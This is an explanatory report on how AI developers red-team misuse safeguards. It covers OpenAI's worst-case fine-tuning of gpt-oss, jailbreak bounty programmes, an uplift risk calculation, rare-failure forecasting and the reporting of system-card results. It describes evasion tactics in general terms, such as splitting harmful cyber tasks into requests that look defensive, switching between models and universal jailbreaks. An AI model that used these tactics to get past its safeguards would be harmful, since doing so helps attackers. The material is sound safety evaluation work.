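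A developer can also have its own experts play the attacker, using resources that few outsiders have. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a model with freely downloadable weights, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. But an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model, so its original refusals offer little protection.

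OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They simulated an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which gave them an advantage over most such attackers.

#### The comparison and its result

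Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. They also compared the retrained model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to find out how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

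On OpenAI's main biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four other tests run by OpenAI and SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, all the models scored below the median of 42 percent for scientists with PhDs, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

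In cybersecurity, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the original gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden in a live network probably could not.

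The study concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The comparison depended partly on timing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI's work was still under way. Both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss looked less significant than it would have a few weeks earlier.

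Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer direction for an error. But they warn that many releases could together make open models much more dangerous, even if each one is a small step that looks unimportant.

The researchers may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve with gpt-oss itself. They had fairly little training data and used simple tools, and most of the tests were harmless proxy tasks. The study is good evidence of what a well-funded team could do with gpt-oss in August 2025, but its estimate becomes less reliable over time because the weights remain public and attackers can use newer methods.

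#### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the methods. It gave them an early draft and other unpublished information, and held a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent.

The review improved the test. METR (2025) asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier version had overstated the models' ability, so OpenAI corrected it and retested them all. OpenAI also added training data for this skill, introduced a similar test with procedures that are not available online, and explained its assumptions about the attacker. It declined a request to try a stronger setup on every test because it expected little further gain.

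The reviewers had a narrow task. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and publishes the new weights, which other people could then develop further.

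METR's main unresolved concern was the threshold for High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or explain how it had set them. An outsider can check that the retrained model generally scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the level that would have worried OpenAI. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper at OpenAI's request, but says it did not change its conclusions.

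### Testing after release

The people who could not take part in the test can attack the model once it is public. Clymer and colleagues' example developer plans for this with three policies:

1. It tests the model's capabilities and safeguards before launch, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below its threshold.
2. It keeps testing while the model is in use, and gives the red team months to look for new attacks and buy or copy those that others have found.
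3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within a month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

Together, the second and third policies make up for much of the time that testers lack before launch. In Clymer and colleagues' example simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices need time to carry out an attack. A developer that responds within one month would be in time, though the three months depend on the figures they chose. Clymer and colleagues and NIST's first draft both suggest practising the response before launch.

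#### Reward programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI have standing programmes that pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks related to biology. The table gives the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* as of May 2026 and the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on July 9.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The latest, most advanced model, with its current classifiers | GPT-5.6 and later frontier models |
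| Highest reward | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Partial success | A sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are | Smaller awards at the company's discretion |
| How to join | Apply at any time, through HackerOne | Apply at any time, directly to OpenAI |
| Confidentiality | Nondisclosure agreement | Nondisclosure agreement |

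Rewards have increased. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in its first programme for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI was still offering $25,000 in April 2026. Anthropic also gives participants free access to a copy of the protected model, so they don't have to pay for thousands of failed attempts.

The rules can still exclude attacks that would work for a criminal. Under the April terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a participant had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. The full reward went only to the first person to do so. Someone who used a different prompt for each question could get at most a partial award, even though an attacker could obtain the same five answers that way. But Clymer and colleagues' testers can use any number of prompts and combine the results.

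Confidentiality gives the developer time to fix a jailbreak before attackers learn about it. But Anthropic's participants need permission to disclose even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. If the same method works on a competitor's model, the person who found it can't warn the competitor without Anthropic's consent.

#### Reporting jailbreaks from outside a programme

Some people will find a jailbreak without having joined a programme. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* provides a form for anyone to report universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks.

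In its first draft, NIST recommended publishing a policy that explains how to report such problems and how the company will respond. It also recommended a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the policy. Without that promise, an honest user who finds a jailbreak might not report it for fear of losing their account.

The developer then has to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public jailbreak scores highest on the last factor, while one that took a specialist months to find can score zero.

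This partly corrects for testers being more skilled than novices, because a jailbreak that only a specialist could find raises the score less. But the developer has to update the score if someone posts the method online. A low score for a confidential report is also accurate only if no attacker finds the same method independently, which is a reasonable assumption for a novice but not for a state.

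#### Using real attacks to revise the tests

Once the model is public, the developer can also learn from the attackers it catches. NIST recommends using real cases to describe likely attackers and updating those descriptions as new evidence appears. After the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, a developer following this advice would include attackers who use software to link many steps together. NIST also recommends comparing the red team's resources with the attacker's, so the developer would then need to give its cyber testers similar software.

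NIST's first draft also recommended using red teams to check whether malicious users can avoid detection. A developer that revises its tests using only the attackers it has caught will prepare for the careless ones. Testers who try to stay hidden can show which kinds of attack are missing from the developer's records.

In the second draft, NIST suggests comparing earlier risk predictions with what happened after similar models became public. Suppose a red team needed 40 hours to break a model's safeguards before launch, and the developer later finds that ordinary users do it in two hours. The developer would have good reason to distrust the team's next estimate, even if it can't yet explain the difference.

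## Correcting for the gap when estimating risk

Testers will differ from real attackers however carefully a developer designs a test, but the developer can allow for the remaining differences when estimating risk from the results. Clymer and colleagues describe a calculation for this, which they call an "uplift model". It uses the delay that safeguards caused the red team to estimate the expected harm per year from releasing the AI model.

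A developer doesn't need this calculation if getting past the safeguards generally takes more time than the model's help would save, because attackers then gain little from the model. Clymer and colleagues intend the calculation for less clear-cut results.

### From delay to expected harm

Every year, some people try to cause harm through the pathway the developer is worried about. Each works for a certain time before giving up, and those who keep going longer are more likely to succeed. An unprotected model speeds them up, so more of them succeed before they give up. Safeguards slow them down, because they must spend time finding jailbreaks and replacing banned accounts. The developer estimates how many attempts would succeed with the protected model and subtracts the number that would succeed with no model. It then multiplies the difference by the damage from each success.

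The calculation needs these inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | How the time that attackers invest varies between them | Experts on the threat |
| p₀(t) | Chance of success after time t without the model | Experts on the threat |
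| p₁(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unprotected model | The same experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Hazardous requests per day by an attacker with the unprotected model | The same experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | The red team, through its evasion-cost curves |

The only thing missing is p₂(t), the chance of success with the protected model. Nobody can measure it directly, so Clymer and colleagues derive it from the unprotected case:

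p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

An attacker with the unprotected model makes Q requests a day, so they reach request number r after r/Q days. With safeguards, they reach the same point E(r) days later, and their chance of success there is the same. The expected harm per year without the model (R₀), the expected harm with the protected model (R₂) and the added harm (U) are then:

R₀ = aD ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

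R₂ = aD ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

U = R₂ − R₀

The integrals average the chance of success over all attackers, according to how long each one is willing to work.

The paper's printed equation for R₀ uses p₁, the success curve for the unprotected model, instead of p₀. This appears to be a misprint, because the paper defines p₀ but uses it in no equation. With p₁, the added harm could never be positive, and it would become more negative as the safeguards improved. The version here uses p₀.

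### An invented example

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack. Sixty give up after 40 days, 30 after 120 and 10 after 240. With the unprotected model, attackers reach a first stage after 30 days, a second after 90 and a third after 180. Their chance of success is 0.1 percent at the first stage, 1 percent at the second and 3 percent at the third.

The red team finds that safeguards delay attackers by a total of 60 days at the first stage, 90 at the second and 180 at the third. Attackers therefore reach the three stages after 90, 180 and 360 days. The table shows each group's chance of success by the time it gives up.

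| Attackers | Without the model | Unprotected model | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who invest 40 days | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 30 who invest 120 days | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 who invest 240 days | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Added by the model | | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The unprotected model would add 0.58 successes a year, or about one every 21 months. With safeguards, it would add 0.05, or one every 20 years. If each success killed 1,000 people, expected added deaths would fall from 580 a year to 50.

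The developer can then test how the estimate changes if real attackers are faster than the red team. If they needed half the red team's time to get past the safeguards, they would reach the stages after 60, 135 and 270 days. No group would reach a further stage before giving up, so the estimate would stay at 0.05 added successes a year. But if they needed only a quarter of the time, the 120-day group would reach the second stage and the 240-day group would reach the third. The estimate would rise to 0.52 a year, almost as many as with no safeguards. If the developer's limit were 100 expected deaths a year, the model would pass if attackers needed half the red team's time but fail if they needed a quarter.

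The jump is sudden because the example has only three stages, and a realistic success curve would rise more gradually. But the example shows why the developer needs to know how much faster attackers would have to be to change the conclusion (here, about three times as fast), and not just that the red team was "probably better than a novice".

How much attackers vary also matters, since some find jailbreaks much sooner than others. Suppose one in ten attackers in the example needs only a quarter of the red team's time and the rest need all of it. The added successes then double to about 0.10 a year. A developer that used only the average delay would still estimate 0.05, because a few fast attackers barely change the average.

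### A sudden universal jailbreak

Safeguards that hold at launch may fail later, so Clymer and colleagues also simulate the release of a universal jailbreak. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times, and the safeguards stop working completely on a chosen day. Clymer and colleagues combine many such runs and track the annual risk.

Before the jailbreak, the risk levels off after the model has been available for many months. It rises quickly once the jailbreak appears and levels off again at a higher value. With the paper's example figures, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, so the planned one-month response would be in time.

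The risk takes time to rise after a universal jailbreak appears because the jailbreak speeds up only the work attackers have left to do. In the invented example, someone willing to work for 240 days reaches the first stage on day 90. If a universal jailbreak appears that day and stays available, they reach the second stage on day 150 and the third on day 240, just before giving up. Their chance of success is then 3 percent instead of 1 percent. If the developer fixes the jailbreak after a month, the attacker is only halfway to the second stage by then.

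The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's one month begins when it identifies the problem. If attackers share the method privately and the red team takes ten weeks to notice, a one-month response comes too late.

An attacker who expects a fix also has a reason to ask for everything at once. They could spend the month collecting answers for the whole project, then work through them after the developer has closed the gap. The simulation leaves out this stockpiling, although the damage is limited because the attacker couldn't ask about problems they hadn't yet encountered.

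Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. A widely publicised jailbreak might well attract new attackers. They would start from nothing and still need months, so the risk might not cross the threshold much sooner, but it would eventually settle at a higher level.

### The six assumptions

The main calculation relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can make them all conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

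Two of the assumptions concern the pace of an attack: novices need at least two weeks to succeed, and they aim for a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more. Both are plausible for biological weapons, because laboratory work takes up most of the time. They are much less plausible for cyberattacks, because attackers already use software that sends a model one request after another. The developer can set the daily number of requests to an upper limit for the whole attack, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. But if that limit is in the thousands, an attacker with a reusable jailbreak can complete in an afternoon the work that the calculation spreads over weeks.

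The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly over time, and treats time as the only way the model affects risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found reasons to doubt both assumptions. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the increase in risk, and none was the most important across the scenarios.

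In the invented example, suppose the protected model leads 200 people to try instead of 100. Expected successes with the model double to 0.26 a year. Without the model there would still be 100 attempts and 0.08 expected successes, so the model now adds 0.18 a year instead of 0.05. A developer can account for this by assuming more attempts with the model than without it. If the model would help attackers choose more valuable targets, the developer can likewise assume more damage per success with the model.

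The next assumption is that attempts are independent. Even when they aren't, the expected number of successes is still the sum of the individual chances, so dependence alone doesn't make the estimate wrong. But the estimate can be too low if it leaves out something that raises many people's chances at once, such as a shared jailbreak or instructions from someone who has already succeeded. Links between attempts also make the outcome less predictable. An average of 0.05 successes a year could mean one attack every 20 years or five attacks in a single year each century.

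Finally, Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected model, only more slowly. But real attackers adapt, and some have taken refused requests to a competitor's model or split them into harmless-looking pieces, which can be quicker than finding a jailbreak. Unless the red team was allowed to do the same, the delays it measures will be longer than the ones these attackers face.

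This assumption can also produce impossible results. If the delays in the example were twice as long, the most patient attackers would have a 0.1 percent chance of success with the protected model and a 0.5 percent chance without it, which would imply that releasing the model prevents attacks. But those attackers would stop wasting time on the model, so the developer should treat its effect on them as zero.

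These corrections help only if the safeguards are running. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place, which can fail for reasons that no red team would discover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors are a small and identifiable group, but the delays measured on the public product did not apply to them.

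### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer may test a few thousand prompts, while its users send billions. Kaur's figures show that finding no failures in a small test is weak evidence against rare ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from the same test by measuring how close each prompt came to working.

A model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the two-hundredth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's "elicitation probability", p. Most prompts have a tiny one, but what matters after release is the riskiest prompt that anyone sends. Their method has four steps:

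1. Estimate p for every prompt in a small test.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest score among a much larger number of prompts, n.

If c and d are the slope and intercept of the line, the forecast comes from solving

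log(1/n) = cψ + d

for ψ and converting the result back to a probability. The straight line is an approximation from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then checked the forecast. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, this rose to 86 percent.

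The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

The forecasts' average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even errors this large made little practical difference, but a developer can't assume that when the harm is catastrophic.

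To save computing power, Jones and colleagues also limited most of their tests to measuring the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, although a model can give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

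The method can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts is sent once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the prompts' elicitation probabilities. The result can be high even when no individual prompt looks dangerous.

This corrects for the number of prompts but not for who sends them. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. Someone who spends a month developing a universal jailbreak does adapt. The forecasts are therefore best suited to estimating how often large numbers of unsophisticated users will succeed, and a developer still needs a red team to measure E(r) for more persistent attackers. Jones and colleagues also didn't check forecasts more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and going from a thousand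 prompts to billions means extrapolating by at least six.

### Safety margins

A developer can also leave room for error by acting before its risk estimate reaches the limit. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether each risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, capabilities the evaluators failed to draw out, attackers who get around the safeguards, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

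Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't give a size, so two developers could both comply and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In the invented example, a margin that divides the red team's delays by two doesn't change the estimate, but one that divides them by four raises it tenfold.

Developers' own frameworks don't settle how to account for later enhancements either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one of them at 25 percent on this. The developer mentioned a "safety buffer" but didn't explain which enhancements it had tried or how it had forecast future ones. The review also recommends more detail on how the developer allows for reasoning models, whose performance users can often improve just by giving them more computing power.

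Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers putting more high-quality effort into elicitation than an attacker would, but concludes that this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. There is always some way to improve a model's performance, so evaluators have no obvious point at which to stop. The paper leaves open how much effort is right.

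For cyberattacks, testers can at least measure part of the margin. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators normally use. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens, and they solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

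A developer that sees this pattern can run the test at several token budgets and estimate what an attacker with a larger budget would achieve. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is about five percentage points per doubling, so an attacker who used 100 million tokens might reach 35 percent. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, which many attackers could afford.

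The pattern can't continue forever, because success rates can't exceed 100 percent, and it may not hold outside cybersecurity. It also can't predict gains from new techniques. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5 to 71 percent on one type of software flaw because of better scaffolding, and nobody could have predicted that by giving the old scaffolding a larger budget.

### Expert judgement

Experts supply most of the inputs to Clymer and colleagues' calculation, because there are too few real attacks to derive them from. The quality of the result therefore depends on how well the experts estimate unfamiliar probabilities and on how the developer questions them.

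Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, recommend the IDEA protocol. Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group, and each privately revises their numbers. A computer draws random values from each expert's ranges thousands of times and combines them to produce a range of possible risks instead of a single figure.

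In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues used this procedure for one scenario, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. They invited 43 experts, and nine accepted. Each had to provide about 50 sets of estimates, which took weeks or months. The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chance that a particular step would succeed. One expert's estimate of a value with AI was only a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

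For the other scenarios, the researchers asked a language model to play five experts. In the one scenario that both the model and human experts assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. Simulated experts are much cheaper, but a developer that wants a conservative estimate shouldn't rely on them for the number of attackers or the damage.

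#### How accurate experts have been

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial provided a rare chance to check experts' predictions. Before the results were known, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated how many novices would complete the core tasks. These are the median forecasts, as given by Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*:

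| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate estimates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the result may not replicate. But a developer that asks only subject specialists could get worse estimates than one that also includes skilled forecasters.

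The virologists overestimated what novices could do both with a model and without one. The first error is cautious because it makes the estimate of added risk too high. The second makes the estimate too low, because the developer subtracts what novices can do without the model from what they can do with it.

Experts have also underestimated AI. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected that no model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Together, the two surveys suggest that experts underestimated how well models would do on written tests and overestimated how much that performance would help beginners in a laboratory.

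The same survey asked 46 experts for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. A red team's results would not show the effect of screening. In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, screening would lower the chance of success with or without the model.

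In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the range narrowed. This is a good reason to show experts the evidence and let them compare answers, though their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right.

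The forecasters also expected risk to rise by a smaller factor than laboratory skill. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent when they were asked to imagine that a future trial found a fivefold improvement with AI. One reason may be that the estimate includes accidents and attacks by experts, which don't depend on a novice's laboratory skills. A developer therefore can't estimate the risk with AI by multiplying the overall risk of an outbreak by the uplift from a trial.

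### The objection of false precision

In the calculation behind a figure such as 0.05 added successes a year, only the delays come from a test. The other inputs are experts' estimates, and a reader who sees only the final number may take it for a measurement and trust it more than those experts do. A developer under pressure to release a model could also adjust a few uncertain inputs until the result falls below its threshold.

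Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but a developer should be cautious if its conclusion depends heavily on the details. Murray and colleagues are even more cautious about their cyber estimates and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions for now. They publish the numbers so that experts can identify exactly where they disagree.

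The reply is partly convincing, because a developer that avoids numbers still has to guess. If it writes that safeguards reduce the risk "significantly", it has made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how long they will persist, but nobody can see or challenge those assumptions. Murray and colleagues point out that such a vague claim is also hard to prove wrong. By contrast, if a developer predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays the same, the prediction has clearly failed.

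They also cite aviation, where US rules limit certain catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. But aviation authorities can check their estimates against decades of flight and accident records. Little comparable data exists for AI misuse, so a similar threshold would be much harder to enforce.

The calculation is also more trustworthy for comparing safeguards than for checking expected harm against a fixed limit. In the invented example, safeguards cut the added risk from 0.58 successes a year to 0.05, or by about 91 percent. That percentage would be the same with ten attempts a year or 1,000, and whatever the damage per success, because both figures cancel out. A developer can therefore compare two sets of safeguards even if it has little idea how many attempts there will be. To check expected harm against a limit, however, it needs that number. With 1,000 deaths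 per success, the protected model in the example would add 10 expected deaths a year if there were 20 attempts and 250 if there were 500. If the limit is 100, whether the model meets it depends on the number of attempts, which red teams can't measure.

Confidence in a safety case also falls as the case depends on more claims. If a developer is 95 percent sure of each of ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. Clymer and colleagues' example has more than ten supporting claims, many of which rest on expert assessment. The claims aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But a developer that reports only the estimated harm leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong.

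Developers don't have to use numbers. The Code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as probabilities and sums of money, and UK AISI presents the calculation as one way to connect safeguard tests to decisions. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers chemical and biological weapons, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes that part as less formalised than the company's analysis of misaligned AI.

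## Reporting red-team results and acting on them

Outsiders can judge a developer's red-team tests, and its corrections to the results, only from what the developer publishes, usually in a system card. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68 percent of them internally, so readers usually depend on the same company for both the test and the account of it. The few outside evaluators often work with several developers, and some receive funding from a developer they help evaluate.

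### What a reader needs to know

Two published standards cover much of what a report should contain. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning the results can stand in for how the model behaves outside the test, and to be reproducible, meaning other people could repeat the test and get consistent results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

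The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a red-team result, with the closest requirement in each standard.

| What to report | EU Code | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker the test represents | External validity | Type of attacker, route to harm and ability of concern |
| Who tested, and who paid them | Rules on qualifications and independence | Background of graders and of people in comparison groups |
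| The model version and its active safeguards | Reproducibility | Both |
| The testers' access and information | Reproducibility | Methods used to draw out the model's abilities |
| Hours, people and attempts | Reproducibility | Number of test runs |
| How graders judged the answers | Reproducibility | Grading method and agreement between graders |
| Successes and failures | Random samples of inputs and outputs, for the regulator | Typical or best scores, with their uncertainty |
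| Known differences from real attackers | External validity | Major limits on the test's relevance to the threat |
| Any correction for those differences | External validity | How the evidence supports the conclusion |
| What the developer withheld, and why | Published summaries may omit sensitive details | A statement from an independent party who has seen the details |

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and caution that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or uplift trials. Its checklist has no item for the hours a red team spent attacking or for who funded the evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) fills part of this gap by providing a format for reporting the limits on evaluators' resources and any independent review of their work. STREAM also rates only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test,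 and readers would still have to judge the test themselves.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of good reporting that describes the attacker as a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. This makes it clear that the result does not cover a team of experienced virologists. They also warn that developers who publish only results from models with safeguards switched on can make the models look less dangerous than they are.

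A report can explain in a few sentences who paid for a test and who controlled the text. METR (2026) began its November summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 with a note on independence. METR had worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. The evaluation concerned the model's ability to do AI research, but misuse testers could include a similar note, as far as their contracts allow. Without it, readers wouldn't know that the company could edit an outsider's findings.

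Some details would help attackers if published. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these to an independent party, such as a government institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. Often the developer can also publish a redacted version. One of their examples is a test question about modifying a pathogen. The pathogen and the steps are blacked out, but readers can still see how long and technical a good answer has to be.

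Several developers already share details privately with outside organisations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). This protects the information, but only those organisations can then spot a mistake in the method.

### Reading a system card from September 2026

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model, but Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but outsiders attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and a mix of internal and outside experts tested how much the model could help with weapons. The table shows what Anthropic reports in the sections on these two tests.

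| What to report | Attacks on cyber safeguards | Expert questioning about weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Not given | People with a basic technical background, and well-resourced teams |
| Testers and payment | Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, under contract, and Gray Swan; no amounts | Internal and outside experts, not named; payment not given |
| Version | Fable 5.1 | Generally an earlier helpful-only version |
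| Access | What testers knew about the safeguards is not given | Web search, research tools and extended reasoning |
| Effort | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests by Trajectory Labs; 6,700 prompts by 10a Labs | Not given |
| Grading | A review of the transcripts behind each reported break | Experts rated the scenarios they had produced |
| Results | Successes and failures | Ratings, including disagreements |
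| Differences from attackers | Not discussed | Users without expertise miss errors that experts catch |
| Correction | None given | None given |
| Withheld | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic's account of Trajectory Labs' work is the most useful part because it describes the partial successes. The testers had to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. They reported 11 possible breaks, but a review of the transcripts, apparently by Anthropic, found that one involved only permitted work to find and patch a flaw. In the other ten, the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational. Six of these sessions produced no working attack. In the remaining four, the testers got a working attack, but only by also using a second, less capable model.

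Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 added little and the four sessions are no cause for alarm. But Anthropic reports no test of this in that section, although it could have run the weaker model alone on the same four tasks. This matters because real attackers already split up their requests and move between models.

An outside team found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours, and the safeguards blocked requests that revealed the harmful goal. Anthropic claims more broadly that jailbreaking its safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The outside tests alone can't establish this for an attacker who has several months. It is also unclear how many people shared the 74 hours, which could be one person working for two weeks or ten people working for a day.

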